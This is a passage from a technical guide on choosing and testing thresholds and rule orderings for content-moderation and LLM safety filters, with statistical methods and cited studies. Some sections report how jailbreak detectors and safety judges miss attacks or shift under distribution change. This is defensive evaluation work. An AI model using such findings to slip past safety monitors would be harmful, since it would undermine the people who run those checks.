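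Lowering the threshold on a single score can only add flags, but two rules that use different facts may each catch items that the other misses. Suppose rule A catches 40 harmful items that B misses, and B catches 22 that A misses. McNemar's test uses only these 62 disagreements, because the items on which the rules agree don't show which rule is better. If the rules were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 22 would happen about 3% of the time.

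Ahad and colleagues report far more one-sided disagreements. With Llama's scores and a threshold of zero, moving a value from the user to a tool changed the filter's decision in 20 of the 24 cases, always from allow to flag. If changes in either direction were equally likely, all 20 would go the same way about twice in a million attempts.

### Many items from one user

All these calculations assume the items are independent, but a single user may have sent hundreds of similar messages. Suppose the 1,000 harmful items came from 50 users who sent 20 each. If the judge flags one of a user's messages, it will probably flag the rest.

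A standard correction divides the number of items by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of items per user and *ρ* is the correlation between the results for two items from the same user. With *m* = 20 and *ρ* = 0.5, the divisor is 10.5, so the 1,000 items give about as much precision as 95 independent ones. The interval for the true-positive rate at a threshold of 0.8 then widens to 61–79%.

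An operator who doesn't know *ρ* can use a bootstrap instead. The program draws 50 users at random from the 50 in the log, so some may appear more than once and others not at all, and calculates the true-positive rate on all their messages. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range of the middle 95% of results. Ahad and colleagues likewise count the 96 authorized test conditions from their 24 cases as 24 independent units. For 420 runs of an agent on 14 tasks, they resample the tasks rather than the runs.

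Related items can also make a threshold look far more stable than it is. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a chatbot's safety training. One set, called SAA, contained 500 jailbreaks that repeated the same request with different strings of text attached. At a false-positive rate of 5.4%, one detector caught 11.4% of them, with a binomial interval of only about three points either way. But at a false-positive rate of 7.6%, it caught all 500, because their scores were so close together that a small change in the threshold was enough to catch the rest. Tehabsim and colleagues then applied the same attack to 850 different requests and found nearly the same detection rate, 11.2%. The attack's common template therefore seems to matter more than the repeated request, and grouping these prompts by request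 or by user wouldn't have been enough to account for how they were related.

### The best of many thresholds

When an operator tries many rules and keeps the one with the best result, that rule will usually do worse later, because part of its result was luck. For example, an operator might test 20 unrelated rules on 1,000 harmless items and accept any rule that flags 10 or fewer, a cap of 1%. If every rule has a true false-positive rate of 1.5%, each has about a 12% chance of passing by luck, and the chance that at least one passes is about 92%.

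The effect is weaker within a single sweep because neighbouring thresholds flag nearly the same items, so their measured rates tend to err in the same direction. But if the operator takes the lowest threshold whose measured false-positive rate is within the cap, that threshold's true rate will still exceed the cap about half the time.

The best threshold may also be hard to locate. Goehausen and Sousa divided 12,111 prompts into five parts and chose a threshold for each part using only data from the other four. The five thresholds ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, almost half the scale, although Goehausen and Sousa describe them as tightly clustered. F1 stayed between 98.5% and 98.7%, which suggests that it barely depended on the threshold. The preprint's figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were attacks, and with so few harmless prompts, false alarms have little effect on F1. On live traffic,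 thresholds of 0.20 and 0.65 could produce very different review queues.

The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold on one part of the log and measure it on a part that had no influence on the choice. All of a user's items should go into the same part, and so should near-duplicates. Otherwise a spam message that helped set the threshold may turn up again in the test. The operator can use the held-out part only once, because a threshold adjusted in response to the result needs new test data. In their comparisons with competitors, Goehausen and Sousa tune the threshold and calculate F1 on the same items, and they acknowledge that this makes the F1 slightly too high.

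Holding out data makes the test estimate less precise, because the test uses fewer items. If half of the 1,000 harmful items go into the test, the interval for a true-positive rate of 70% widens from about ±2.8 percentage points to ±4.0.

If the operator chooses a threshold on March's items and tests it on April's, the result will reflect new slang, new users and new attacks, as well as any luck in how well the threshold did on March's items. A random split can't reveal such changes because both parts come from the same weeks.

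### Thresholds with a guarantee

Some methods choose a threshold and limit its error rate on new items in the same step. They need calibration data, labelled items that the operator sets aside for choosing the threshold. Suppose the operator has 2,000 harmless calibration items and wants a false-positive rate of at most 1%. The naive rule accepts any threshold that flags 20 or fewer of them.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, make this rule slightly stricter. Their method takes the least conservative setting that satisfies

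*n*/(*n* + 1) × *R* + *B*/(*n* + 1) ≤ *α*,

where *n* is the number of calibration items, *R* is the average loss measured on them, *B* is the largest loss that one item can cause and *α* is the permitted average. For false positives, each flagged harmless item counts as a loss of 1. If *k* of the items are flags, the condition becomes (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ *α*, which allows 19 flags among the 2,000 items.

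This works because a new harmless item from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 2,001 places when ranked among the calibration items, an assumption called exchangeability. The filter flags the new item only if it lands in the top 20, which has a probability of 20/2,001, just under 1%. However, the guarantee holds only on average over many possible calibration sets. An operator has just one set, and the threshold chosen on it could easily have a true false-positive rate of 1.2%.

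An earlier method offers a stronger promise. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to be tested:

1. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration labels.
2. For each one, assume that its true error rate is above the cap.
3. Calculate a p-value, which here is the chance of measuring so few errors if the true rate were exactly at the cap.
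4. Certify the thresholds whose p-values are low enough, after allowing for the number of tests.

The fourth step can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted chance of a mistake by the number of candidates. With 100 candidates and an overall chance of 5%, a candidate passes only if its p-value is at most 0.05%. Fixed-sequence testing is less conservative. The operator starts with the strictest threshold, tests each one in turn at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. This needs no correction because the operator sets the order in advance and can't certify any threshold after the first failure.

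For the 2,000 harmless items, exact binomial probabilities give the following limits.

| Method | Flags allowed | What it promises about new items |
|---|---|---|
| Measured rate within the cap | 20 | Nothing |
| Conformal risk control | 19 | At most 1% on average over calibration sets |
| Learn then Test, fixed sequence | 12 | At most 1%, with 95% confidence |
| Learn then Test, Bonferroni with 100 candidates | 6 | At most 1%, with 95% confidence |

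Once Learn then Test has certified several thresholds, the operator may choose among them by any criterion, even one measured on the same data, because the guarantee holds for all of them simultaneously. If no threshold passes, *ShiftGuard* (2026), which applies similar tests to image classifiers, returns "not certified" and reports the error rate as undefined rather than zero. In that case, a filter's operator would need more calibration items, a higher cap or a better judge to certify a threshold.

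Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary and conformal thresholds on 39,935 emails in *ConformalGuard*. They asked language models to score each email for phishing and aimed for a false-positive rate of 1%. For Claude Sonnet 4, the ordinary threshold, chosen on a validation set, gave a false-positive rate of 4.0% on the test set. The conformal threshold reduced this to 0.8% but caught 87.5% of phishing and spam, down from 93.8%.

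Luck in selecting the threshold can't explain all of that gap. The validation set had 1,705 legitimate emails, and a threshold with a true false-positive rate of 4% would almost never flag fewer than 1% of them. Coarse scores probably contributed, since Claude used only 11 different values and a small shift in the threshold could flag a large block of emails with the same score. The conformal method handled these ties safely but couldn't split them. GPT-4o used only ten values, and its conformal threshold gave a false-positive rate of 0.1% and caught just 56.4%. The cap allowed ten times as many false alarms, but the next available threshold would have exceeded it.

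*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) tests thresholds with statistical guarantees on conversations in progress. The monitor raises an alarm as soon as the judge's probability of "safe" falls below a threshold. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues set that threshold either by conformal risk control or by an upper confidence bound, which, like Learn then Test, gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. Both methods controlled false alarms on two collections of harmful interactions. The monitor caught nearly all the harmful outputs on one collection, using a judge trained for that task, but less than 80% on the other, using Llama Guard. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so the share of harmful outputs caught still depends on the information in the judge's scores.

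Conformal risk control also requires a loss that never rises as the setting becomes more conservative. False positives meet this condition, since raising the threshold can't add any. Precision doesn't, because it can fall as the threshold rises, as the six-message example showed. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when the condition fails, the basic method can exceed the permitted loss by a wide margin. They suggest replacing the loss at each setting with the largest loss at that setting or any more conservative one, which restores the guarantee but can make the threshold very strict. Learn then Test doesn't need the condition, so it suits an operator who wants to guarantee a minimum precision.

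### When the traffic changes

All these guarantees assume that new items resemble the calibration items. Bista and colleagues give a bound for when they don't. If the old and new harmless traffic differ by *ε* in total variation distance (the largest gap between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event), the limit on the false-positive rate rises from *α* to *α* + *ε*. For example, if the original limit is 1% and the distance is 5%, the false-positive rate is guaranteed only to be at most 6%.

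A change in the mix of traffic alone can double the false-alarm rate. Suppose the filter flags 0.5% of harmless messages in a service's existing channels and 3% in a new gaming channel, where players joke about killing one another. When the new channel reaches 20% of harmless traffic, the overall rate becomes 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 3% = 1.0%. If the log records the channel, the operator can predict this by sweeping the threshold separately for each channel and weighting the resulting rates by each channel's expected share of harmless traffic. The prediction holds only if the rate within each channel stays the same.

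Tehabsim and colleagues tested thresholds on prompts from a different population than the calibration prompts. They set the thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied them to harmless prompts written by real users, from a collection called ToxicChat. MTK, a detector that reads a chatbot's internal signals, flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of the harmless ToxicChat prompts, depending on the chatbot.

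A calibration set of 200 prompts is small, but Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that chance could explain rates only up to about 9%. MTK also did better with equally small calibration sets from ToxicChat, so the source of the prompts mattered more than their number. MTK was especially vulnerable because it uses other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text, and it gave Dolly prompts lower scores than real users' prompts. But a simpler detector, which uses no such examples and measures only how unusual a text is, still flagged 12.2% to 17.4% of the ToxicChat prompts.

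Recalibrating on real users' prompts brought the false-positive rate back to about 5% but reduced detection. For the chatbot Llama-2, MTK's Dolly threshold had caught an average of 96.5% of jailbreaks across twelve types of attack while flagging 23.6% of harmless ToxicChat prompts. The new threshold flagged 5.4% of those prompts and caught 57.0% of jailbreaks. An operator who had tested MTK's false alarms only on Dolly would have expected to catch 96.5% of attacks at a 5% false-positive rate, which no threshold could achieve on this traffic.

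## How are rule orderings and combined policies compared?

Most decision policies use more than one score. A chat filter might score threats, harassment and spam separately, and its rules might also use the author's standing and the age of the account. The operator can still replay such a policy, because it turns recorded inputs into one action. But several rules may match the same item and specify different actions, so the result depends on how the policy combines the rules.

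### Three ways to combine rules

Suppose a trusted author sends a message that scores 0.95 for threats. One rule allows everything from trusted authors, and another blocks any message that scores 0.90 or above for threats. There are three common ways to settle the conflict:

- First match wins. The filter checks the rules from top to bottom and takes the action of the first one that matches. It allows the message if the allow rule comes first and blocks it if the block rule does.
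- The strictest action wins. The filter checks every rule and takes the most severe action that any matching rule calls for. It blocks the message in either order.
- A combined score decides. The filter turns all the scores into one severity score, usually their maximum or a weighted sum, and compares it with a threshold. Order has no effect, because a sum or a maximum is the same whichever term comes first.

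Salesforce runs the moderation rules for its customers' online communities in a fixed order. Rules that block content run first, then rules that send it to review, then rules that replace parts of it, and finally rules that flag it. Blocking therefore takes priority over review, whatever order the customer wrote the rules in. Hive's commercial moderation service lets the customer choose between triggering only the first matching rule and triggering all of them in order, according to its guide *Defining Moderation Rules*. If all of them are triggered, Hive calls the customer's server once for each matching rule. When one call bans a user and the next only sends a warning, the outcome depends on the server, so a replay would have to include the server's logic.

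When the strictest action wins, an allow rule can't exempt anyone, because any stricter rule that matches overrides it. The operator has to write the exemption into each stricter rule, for example "block if the score is at least 0.90 and the author isn't trusted".

When a filter combines several scores into one severity, the choice of formula can change which messages go to review. For example, one message might score 0.55 for threats and 0.50 for harassment, and another 0.80 and 0, with review required at a severity of 0.60 or more. If severity is the maximum score, only the second message goes to review. If severity is 0.6 times the sum, the first message gets 0.63 and the second gets 0.48, so only the first goes to review. The operator can replay a switch between the two formulas only if the log holds the separate scores.

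*Bandits for Online Calibration*, a workshop paper, describes how Meta has combined handwritten and learned risk models into one ranking score to decide what its human reviewers see. The score gives priority to the more reliable models. Their reliability changes over time, so the system keeps adjusting the calibration. Replaying past decisions would therefore require each model's output and the calibration in force when each decision was made.

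### Swapping two rules

When first match wins, the operator can work out the effect of swapping two neighbouring rules without replaying the whole policy. Call the rules P and Q, with P directly above Q. Every item falls into one of four cases:

1. A rule above P matches the item. That rule decides the item in either order.
2. No rule above P matches, and neither do P and Q. The item goes on to the same later rules in either order.
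3. No rule above P matches, and exactly one of P and Q does. That rule decides the item in either order.
4. No rule above P matches, but both P and Q do. P decides the item before the swap, and Q decides it afterwards.

Swapping two neighbouring rules changes the action for exactly those items that match both rules, that no earlier rule caught, and for which the two rules give different actions. Two neighbouring rules can therefore trade places without changing any decision if they have the same action or never match the same item.

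If the operator moves a rule up past several others, the decision on each item changes at most once, when the rule passes the one that currently decides that item. This assumes that moving a rule doesn't affect which items the rules match. That assumption fails for rules that count earlier blocks, because a new order can change the count.

Moderation API gives every new channel two rules, one that allows trusted authors and, below it, one that blocks banned authors. Swapping them affects only authors who are both trusted and banned. This can happen when a customer's staff promote an author to Trusted by hand, because the promotion stays in place if someone later bans the author. The default order lets that author's messages through, and Moderation API advises customers in its documentation to move the block rule up if they promote authors by hand. Authors with automatic trust levels lose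 their trusted status after violations, so the order rarely matters for customers who don't change trust levels by hand.

### An exemption for researchers

Suppose a chatbot company scores each prompt for the chance that it asks for help with malware. The company has three rules and allows any prompt that matches none of them:

- Exemption: allow the prompt if the user is a verified security researcher.
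- Block: block the prompt if it scores 0.90 or above.
- Review: send the prompt to review if it scores 0.60 or above.

A month's log holds 10,000 prompts, which match the rules as follows.

| Matching rules | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Exemption only | 300 |
| Exemption and review | 40 |
| Exemption, block and review | 25 |
| Review only | 220 |
| Block and review | 60 |
| None | 9,355 |

These six counts are enough to work out the result of every possible order.

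| Order | Blocked | Reviewed | Changes from the current order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption, block, review (current) | 60 | 220 | – |
| Block, exemption, review | 85 | 220 | 25 from allow to block |
| Block, review, exemption | 85 | 260 | 25 from allow to block, 40 from allow to review |
| Exemption, review, block | 0 | 280 | 60 from block to review |
| Review first, the others in either order | 0 | 345 | 60 from block to review, 65 from allow to review |

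Putting the block rule above the exemption changes the decision on the 25 prompts that match both rules. Researchers then keep their exemption for moderately suspicious prompts but lose it for the most suspicious ones, which may be what the company wants. The order "block, review, exemption" runs from strictest to mildest, so it gives the same decisions as a policy that applies the strictest matching action. The exemption still matches 300 prompts in that order, but it changes no decisions because the filter would have allowed those prompts anyway.

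When the review rule comes before the block rule, the block rule never fires, because every prompt that scores at least 0.90 also scores at least 0.60. An operator could easily make this mistake by adding a review rule at the top of the list, and no error message would appear. The replay would reveal the mistake by showing that 60 prompts moved from block to review.

A replay can also count how often each rule fires, but a count of zero doesn't prove that a rule is useless. A rule against requests for nerve agents might match nothing for a year and still be worth keeping. To show that a rule can never fire, the operator has to check that the conditions of earlier rules cover every case it would match. A rule can also stop working because one of its inputs disappears, so Moderation API highlights any rule that refers to a classifier the customer has switched off.

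### What the replay should report

Suppose the company considers two changes together. It would add a rule at the top that blocks any prompt scoring at least 0.80 from an account less than a week old, and raise the review threshold from 0.60 to 0.65. The replay might give this report.

| Result | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Allow to block | 3 |
| Review to block | 18 |
| Block to allow | 0 |
| Review to allow | 50 |
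| Allow or block to review | 0 |
| Block under both policies, but by a different rule | 22 |
| Undecidable, either review or block | 4 |

The decision changes for 71 prompts, or up to 75 if it also changes for the four undecidable ones. Those four are undecidable because they scored between 0.80 and 0.90 and the log doesn't include the age of the account. Three prompts that the filter used to allow are now blocked. They came from researchers with new accounts, and they are blocked because the new rule sits above the exemption. According to the swap result, moving the new rule down one place would unblock exactly those three.

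The report groups the prompts that leave review by where they go, because the consequences differ. The filter would now block 18 of them automatically instead of leaving the decision to a moderator, and nobody would look at the other 50.

The 22 prompts with a new reason are outside the changed set, but the reason still matters if the company tells users why it blocked a prompt. It also matters for later edits, because if the company deleted the old block rule, the new rule would still block those 22 prompts.

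txfence produces a simpler version of this report, without a review category, and lists for each changed entry which of the policy's checks gave a new result. It can also serve as an automatic test before release, which fails if the new policy rejects any action that the old one approved. That makes sense for avoiding disruption to legitimate transactions. A safety filter also needs a test for newly allowed items, since those are the ones through which a faulty rule lets harm pass.

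Some rules are undecidable for reasons other than a missing field. Moderation API's rule list can include a "Casebook" step, which applies the customer's earlier rulings to similar content and abstains when the precedents are weak or conflicting. Its answer to an old item may change as moderators make more rulings, so the replay should mark items that reach this step as undecidable unless the log holds the original answer.

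### Searching for several thresholds together

When a policy has several thresholds, the effects of changing them don't simply add up. Suppose a filter reviews any message that scores at least 0.60 for threats or for harassment. Raising the threats threshold to 0.70 would release 30 messages, and raising the harassment threshold to 0.70 would release 20. Raising both might release 90, because another 40 messages score between 0.60 and 0.70 for both, and raising only one threshold leaves them in review under the other.

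Moderation API advises customers to change one setting at a time so that they know which change affected the queue. This is sensible on live traffic, but an operator with a replay can test each change alone and both together. An operator who tested them only separately would miss those 40 messages. The company's threshold slider also shows how many recent items would gain or lose a flag, but the number of actions that would change may be different, because the allow rule can still let through a newly flagged message from a trusted author.

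Tuning each category separately can also produce a combined policy that misses a precision target. Suppose two rules each flag 90 harmful and 10 harmless messages, so each has 90% precision. If they flag the same harmful messages but different harmless ones, together they flag 90 harmful and 20 harmless messages, and precision drops to 82%.

Trying every combination of thresholds quickly becomes impossible, since ten categories with 100 possible thresholds each give 10²⁰ combinations. In *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization*, Son, Baek and colleagues (2022) proposed a faster way to search for the thresholds that give the highest recall at a required precision. The method is for platforms that buy scores from a moderation service and write their own rules. For example, a children's platform might remove an image if it shows children and either weapons or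 violence.

A computer would normally improve a set of numbers by nudging each one and following the direction that helps. That doesn't work well here, because a tiny change in a threshold usually changes no decisions at all. Son and colleagues get around this in four steps:

1. Replace each score by its rank within its category, because 0.42 may be a high score in one category and a low one in another.
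2. Apply the current thresholds and rules, and calculate the true precision and recall.
3. Estimate how each threshold affects them by treating items near the threshold as if they passed gradually from unflagged to flagged. Ignore the items farther away.
4. Adjust the thresholds slightly to reduce −recall + *α* × max(target precision − precision, 0), where a large *α* heavily penalises missing the target. Then return to the second step.

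The joint search took a few seconds and didn't retrain any model. On a Korean hate-speech dataset with nine categories, where a comment counted as harmful if any category applied, it reached 94.4% recall at a target precision of 90%. Using a threshold of 0.5 for every category reached 90.7%, as did a model trained specifically for this policy, while choosing the thresholds one at a time reached 67.3%. At a target precision of 95%, the joint search reached 85.1% recall and the specially trained model reached 86.9%, while the shared threshold of 0.5 missed the target.

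These comparisons probably overstate the benefit of the joint search. Son and colleagues tried only 0.5 as a shared threshold, and another value might have worked better. They also seem to have tuned and tested the thresholds on the same comments. Their test on Azar, a social app, used a stronger baseline because moderation experts had set the existing thresholds by hand. On 23,596 items with ten categories, the joint search raised recall by a relative 6.5% at a precision of 98.5%. A recall of 50% would have become about 53%, but Son and colleagues kept the actual recall confidential.

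Newer filters often replace a set of classifiers with one language model. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a judge whose operator can set the threshold on the probability of "unsafe" versus "safe". *Controllable Multi-label Video Safety Detection via Adaptive Tversky Policy Optimization* (2026) takes scores for six categories from a model that writes its decisions in sequence, so each score depends on the decisions before it. A high score for weapons, for example, may partly reflect an earlier "yes" for violence. An operator can still apply new thresholds to these scores, but if a new threshold changes an early decision, the later scores don't update.

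In that video study, changing the training improved results more than changing the threshold. A newly trained model reached a precision of 76.2% and a recall of 80.7%, and an otherwise comparable model had lower precision and recall at all five reported thresholds. However, the comparison used one threshold for all six categories, so a joint search over separate thresholds for each category might have narrowed the gap.

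Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, used stored scores to search for three thresholds together. Their judge, Jev, returns the probability that the answer to a developer's question is yes. The filter blocks a prompt with a high score and passes one with a low score to a chatbot. If the score is in between, the chatbot answers and Jev scores the answer before the user sees it. The original thresholds sent only 79 of 970 prompts to this second check, but Cognetti and Krishnamachari stored a second score for all 774 answers that weren't refusals, so they could replay the filter with any thresholds without missing second-stage scores.

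The joint search raised macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless prompts, from 0.935 to 0.951. But a filter with only the first check and a well-chosen threshold reached 0.948, so tuning a single threshold gave most of the improvement. On held-out prompts, the more complex policy didn't consistently do better.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari also replayed the original policy without its second check. The changed set contained 13 answers that the check had blocked, seven to prompts labelled harmful and six to harmless ones. One author read all 13 and judged seven of them harmful. From the totals alone, a reader would have learned only that the check reduced answers to harmful prompts from 47 to 40 of 720 and raised refusals of harmless prompts from 4 to 10 of 250.

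### Rules inside the prompt

An operator can also put rules in the written policy, for example "Don't help with malware, unless the user is a verified researcher." The judge reads the whole policy and returns one judgment, and the log doesn't show how each sentence contributed to it. To see the effect of reordering the rules, the operator has to re-score the items.

The order of a list of prohibitions affects a judge's decisions. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested this in *LPG*, a paper on latent policy guardrails, before building their own judge. They gave four existing judges the same 2,000 test items, first with the rules in their original order and then with the same rules reversed or shuffled. They ran the judges without deliberate randomness.

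| Judge | Same verdict in every order | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, changed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 79.6% | 75.6% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 89.1% | 77.3% | 77.7% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 65.7% | 60.7% | 67.1% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 86.7% | 81.7% | 74.2% |

DynaGuard-8B lost the most accuracy when the order changed, even though it was trained to apply whatever rules the prompt contains. GuardReasoner-3B became more accurate, so the original order isn't always the best. Qwen3-4B with reasoning was about equally accurate in both conditions, although about 11% of its verdicts depended on the order, so accuracy alone can be a poor guide to stability. The large standard deviations of the consistency rates follow from the averages, as they would for any yes-or-no measure, so they aren't further evidence of instability, although Li and colleagues cite them as such.

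Some judges name the rule an item breaks, but this is not enough to replay the deletion of that rule, because an item logged as "unsafe, policy 4" may still be judged unsafe without the fourth rule. Li and colleagues tested this by removing only the rules that an unsafe item broke, so that "safe" became the correct verdict. Qwen3-4B then returned "safe" in 64% of cases, or 82% with reasoning, and DynaGuard-8B did so in only 36%. If the rules had been in code, deleting them would have released all of these items.

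The effect of reversing a rule is no more predictable. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the criteria for grading 1,000 medical conversations while leaving the conversations and answers unchanged. All the verdicts should have reversed too, but only 16.8% did in one group and 32.2% in the other.

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) moved exceptions, the closest equivalent in a prompt to the researchers' exemption, from the middle of a policy to a section at the front. Human annotators checked that the meaning stayed the same. For three of four small judges, this move changed more verdicts than rewording the policy or restructuring its sentences did. Across all these edits, up to 9.1% of verdicts changed beyond the share that changed when the same prompt was rerun. GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger judge, showed no such excess, so stronger models may be less sensitive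 to order. An operator would still have to re-score a sample to know whether that holds for a particular judge and policy.

Weng and colleagues also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe. So the judges do respond to what the policy means, but the operator cannot tell from the stored verdicts which ones would change.

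*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this problem, PolicyShiftBench, which pairs 265 images with different written policies to make 2,000 test cases. For example, a policy for medical education may allow nudity that a family service blocks. For 262 of the images, the correct verdict is "pass" under some policies and "block" under others, so a verdict stored under one policy can't simply be reused for another.

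Song and colleagues score judges on pairs of cases that have the same image but different policies, so the correct verdict differs. A judge gets credit for a pair only if it answers both cases correctly. GuardReasoner-VL-3B had an F1 of 59.2% but a pair score of 3.2%, because it rarely changed its verdict correctly when the policy changed. GPT-5.4 had a similar F1, 57.8%, but a pair score of 45.5%. PolicyShiftGuard-7B, which Song and colleagues trained on such pairs, had an F1 of 76.9% and a pair score of 72.1%.

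The benchmark's labels come from a process much like a replay. Three models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it shows a real weapon or has a medical context, and a majority vote settled disagreements. Code then applied each policy's rules to these facts and labeled the image as blocked if any of seven category rules blocked it. Song and colleagues could therefore label an image under a new policy without running a model on it again. People who judged the cases without seeing the labels agreed with them 88% to 90% of the time.

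An operator could design a live filter in the same way, with a judge that records specific facts and code that applies the policy to them. The operator could then test more policy changes by replay, including new exemptions and new combinations of facts. But the operator would have to choose the facts in advance. If the log records whether an image shows a weapon but not whether the weapon is a toy, testing an exemption for toys would still require running the judge again.

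## Does a replay show which decisions are right?

A replay shows exactly which decisions a candidate policy would change, but only labels can show whether the changes are improvements. In the threshold sweeps above, we assumed that moderators had labelled every item correctly. In practice, most items have no label, and the labelled ones are rarely typical because the current filter largely determines which items people look at.

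### Labelling the changed set

In the first example, raising the review threshold from 0.60 to 0.75 moved 120 messages from review to allow. Suppose a moderator reads all 120 and finds 12 harmful and 108 harmless. The new threshold would therefore miss 12 more harmful messages and raise 108 fewer false alarms. The operator can know this without labelling any of the other 9,880 messages, because both policies make the same decision on each of them. A mistake on one of those messages counts against both policies and cancels out in the comparison:

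errors(*D′*) − errors(*D*) = changed items that *D* gets right − changed items that *D′* gets right.

The candidate makes 12 more misses and 108 fewer false alarms, so it makes 96 fewer errors overall. But if the operator counts a miss as ten false alarms, the 12 new misses equal 120 false alarms, slightly more than the 108 the candidate avoids.

These labels don't show how many harmful messages either policy misses in total. The misses might go from 20 to 32 or from 200 to 212, and the changed set would look the same. Medical researchers run into this limit when they compare two screening tests and examine only the people who test positive. In Broemeling (2011), in *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias*, a hypothetical study gives 82 patients both a CT and an MRI scan for lung cancer. Every patient with at least one positive scan has a biopsy, and the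 21 patients with two negative scans do not. The biopsies confirm 35 cancers, of which CT detected 26 and MRI detected 23. The recall of each scan depends on how many of the 21 unchecked patients have cancer:

| Cancers among the unchecked patients | Recall of CT | Recall of MRI | CT's recall divided by MRI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 66% | 1.13 |
| 21 | 46% | 41% | 1.13 |

The ratio of the two recalls is known with certainty, although the recalls themselves are not. An operator can calculate the same ratio for two policies by labelling every item that at least one of them flags. This requires labelling more than the changed set. Medical trials often give the two tests being compared to different groups of people, and the ratio is then valid only if the disease is equally common in both groups. *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests* (Van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof, 2021)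 discusses a cervical cancer trial in which more women withdrew from the group assigned to the more burdensome test. A replay avoids this problem because it applies both policies to the same items.

Labels on the changed set are also sometimes not enough to tell which policy has the higher F1, since F1 depends on the total number of harmful items. In the example, 80 of the 278 flagged messages were harmful. Raising the threshold increases F1 from 0.42 to 0.53 if the filter missed another 20 harmful messages, but lowers it from 0.127 to 0.120 if the filter missed 900. *When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (2026) measures how many extra labels such comparisons need, using 3,200 pairs of stored predictions on sets of 500 items. Finding the policy with the higher F1 took about 121 labels per pair, or about 75 if a difference of up to 0.01 didn't matter.

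Measures that use the order of the scores need even more labels. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) compared classifiers by accuracy and by a measure that weights each error by the classifier's confidence. Labels on the items where the classifiers disagreed were enough to settle all 108 comparisons of accuracy but none on the other measure. Two classifiers can make identical predictions and still differ in which ones they are most confident about.

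### Labels that depend on the current filter

Some labels are outcomes, such as whether a customer disputes a payment. If a filter blocks the payment, there is no outcome to record. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases the defendant.

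This makes a lenient candidate harder to test than a strict one. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working for a company that wanted to use machine learning to decide on small loans. The records showed whether borrowers had repaid loans that an officer approved and the model would have refused, but there were no repayment records for loans that the officer refused and the model would have approved. Similarly, an operator who wants to block more payments can check whether customers disputed the additional ones, but has no such record for blocked payments it wants to allow.

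Other labels are reviewers' opinions, which are easier to get because a moderator can still read a blocked message. However, moderators mostly see what the filter sends them. According to *Bandits for Online Calibration*, Meta learns how severe a post is only when a person reviews it. Its system therefore reserves some reviews for learning. It adds a margin of uncertainty to the estimated reliability of each risk model, so posts flagged by a model with few reviewed examples move up the queue. This helps Meta notice when a model's reliability has changed, but a post that scores low on every model may still have no chance of review.

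### Why recall looks too high

If reviewers rarely check unflagged items, they find few of the filter's misses, and its recall looks higher than it is. Medical statisticians call this verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer and doctors then biopsy some of them.

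| Scan result | People | Biopsied | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. But doctors biopsied only one in ten of the people with normal scans, so the five cancers they found among them represent about 50. The corrected recall is 67 of 117, or 57%. The correction also lowers the false-positive rate from 42% to 9%.

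The correction assumes that the people who had biopsies were typical of everyone with the same scan result. For a filter, this assumption would fail if moderators checked unflagged messages only after a user complained, because those messages are more likely to be harmful than other unflagged messages.

Even when the assumption holds, the corrected recall can be very imprecise. It would be 77% if the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two cancers instead of five, 87% if they had found one, and 100% if they had found none. Cronin and Vickers simulated a screening study of 5,000 people with a true AUROC of 0.750. When only 10% of them had their disease status verified, the middle 95% of corrected estimates ran from 0.577 to 0.860. Full verification narrowed that range to 0.728–0.774.

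Filters are especially prone to this problem because harmful items are rare among the ones they let through. In the log of 10,000 messages, the filter caught 80 harmful messages and left 9,722 unflagged. Suppose the operator reviews a random sample of 500 unflagged messages. If one is harmful, the estimated recall is 80%. If three are harmful, it is 58%, and if none are, it is 100%.

### Sampling with known probabilities

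An operator can avoid the bias of selective review by choosing items at random, with known probabilities. Suppose a filter blocked 10,000 items and reviewers check a random 200 of them. They find that 30, or 15%, are harmful, which suggests that about 1,500 of all the blocked items were harmful. The usual binomial interval runs from about 10% to 20%, or roughly 1,000 to 2,000 items. Most of the blocks were therefore mistakes, which the operator couldn't have learned from replays.

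The items don't all need the same chance of review. Suppose the operator is considering a higher block threshold that would release the 2,000 lowest-scoring of these items. Only about 40 of them would turn up in a simple random sample of 200. It is better to review 100 of the 2,000 and 100 of the other 8,000. If reviewers find 8 harmful items in the first group and 17 in the second, the estimate is:

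8 × 20 + 17 × 80 = 1,520 harmful items.

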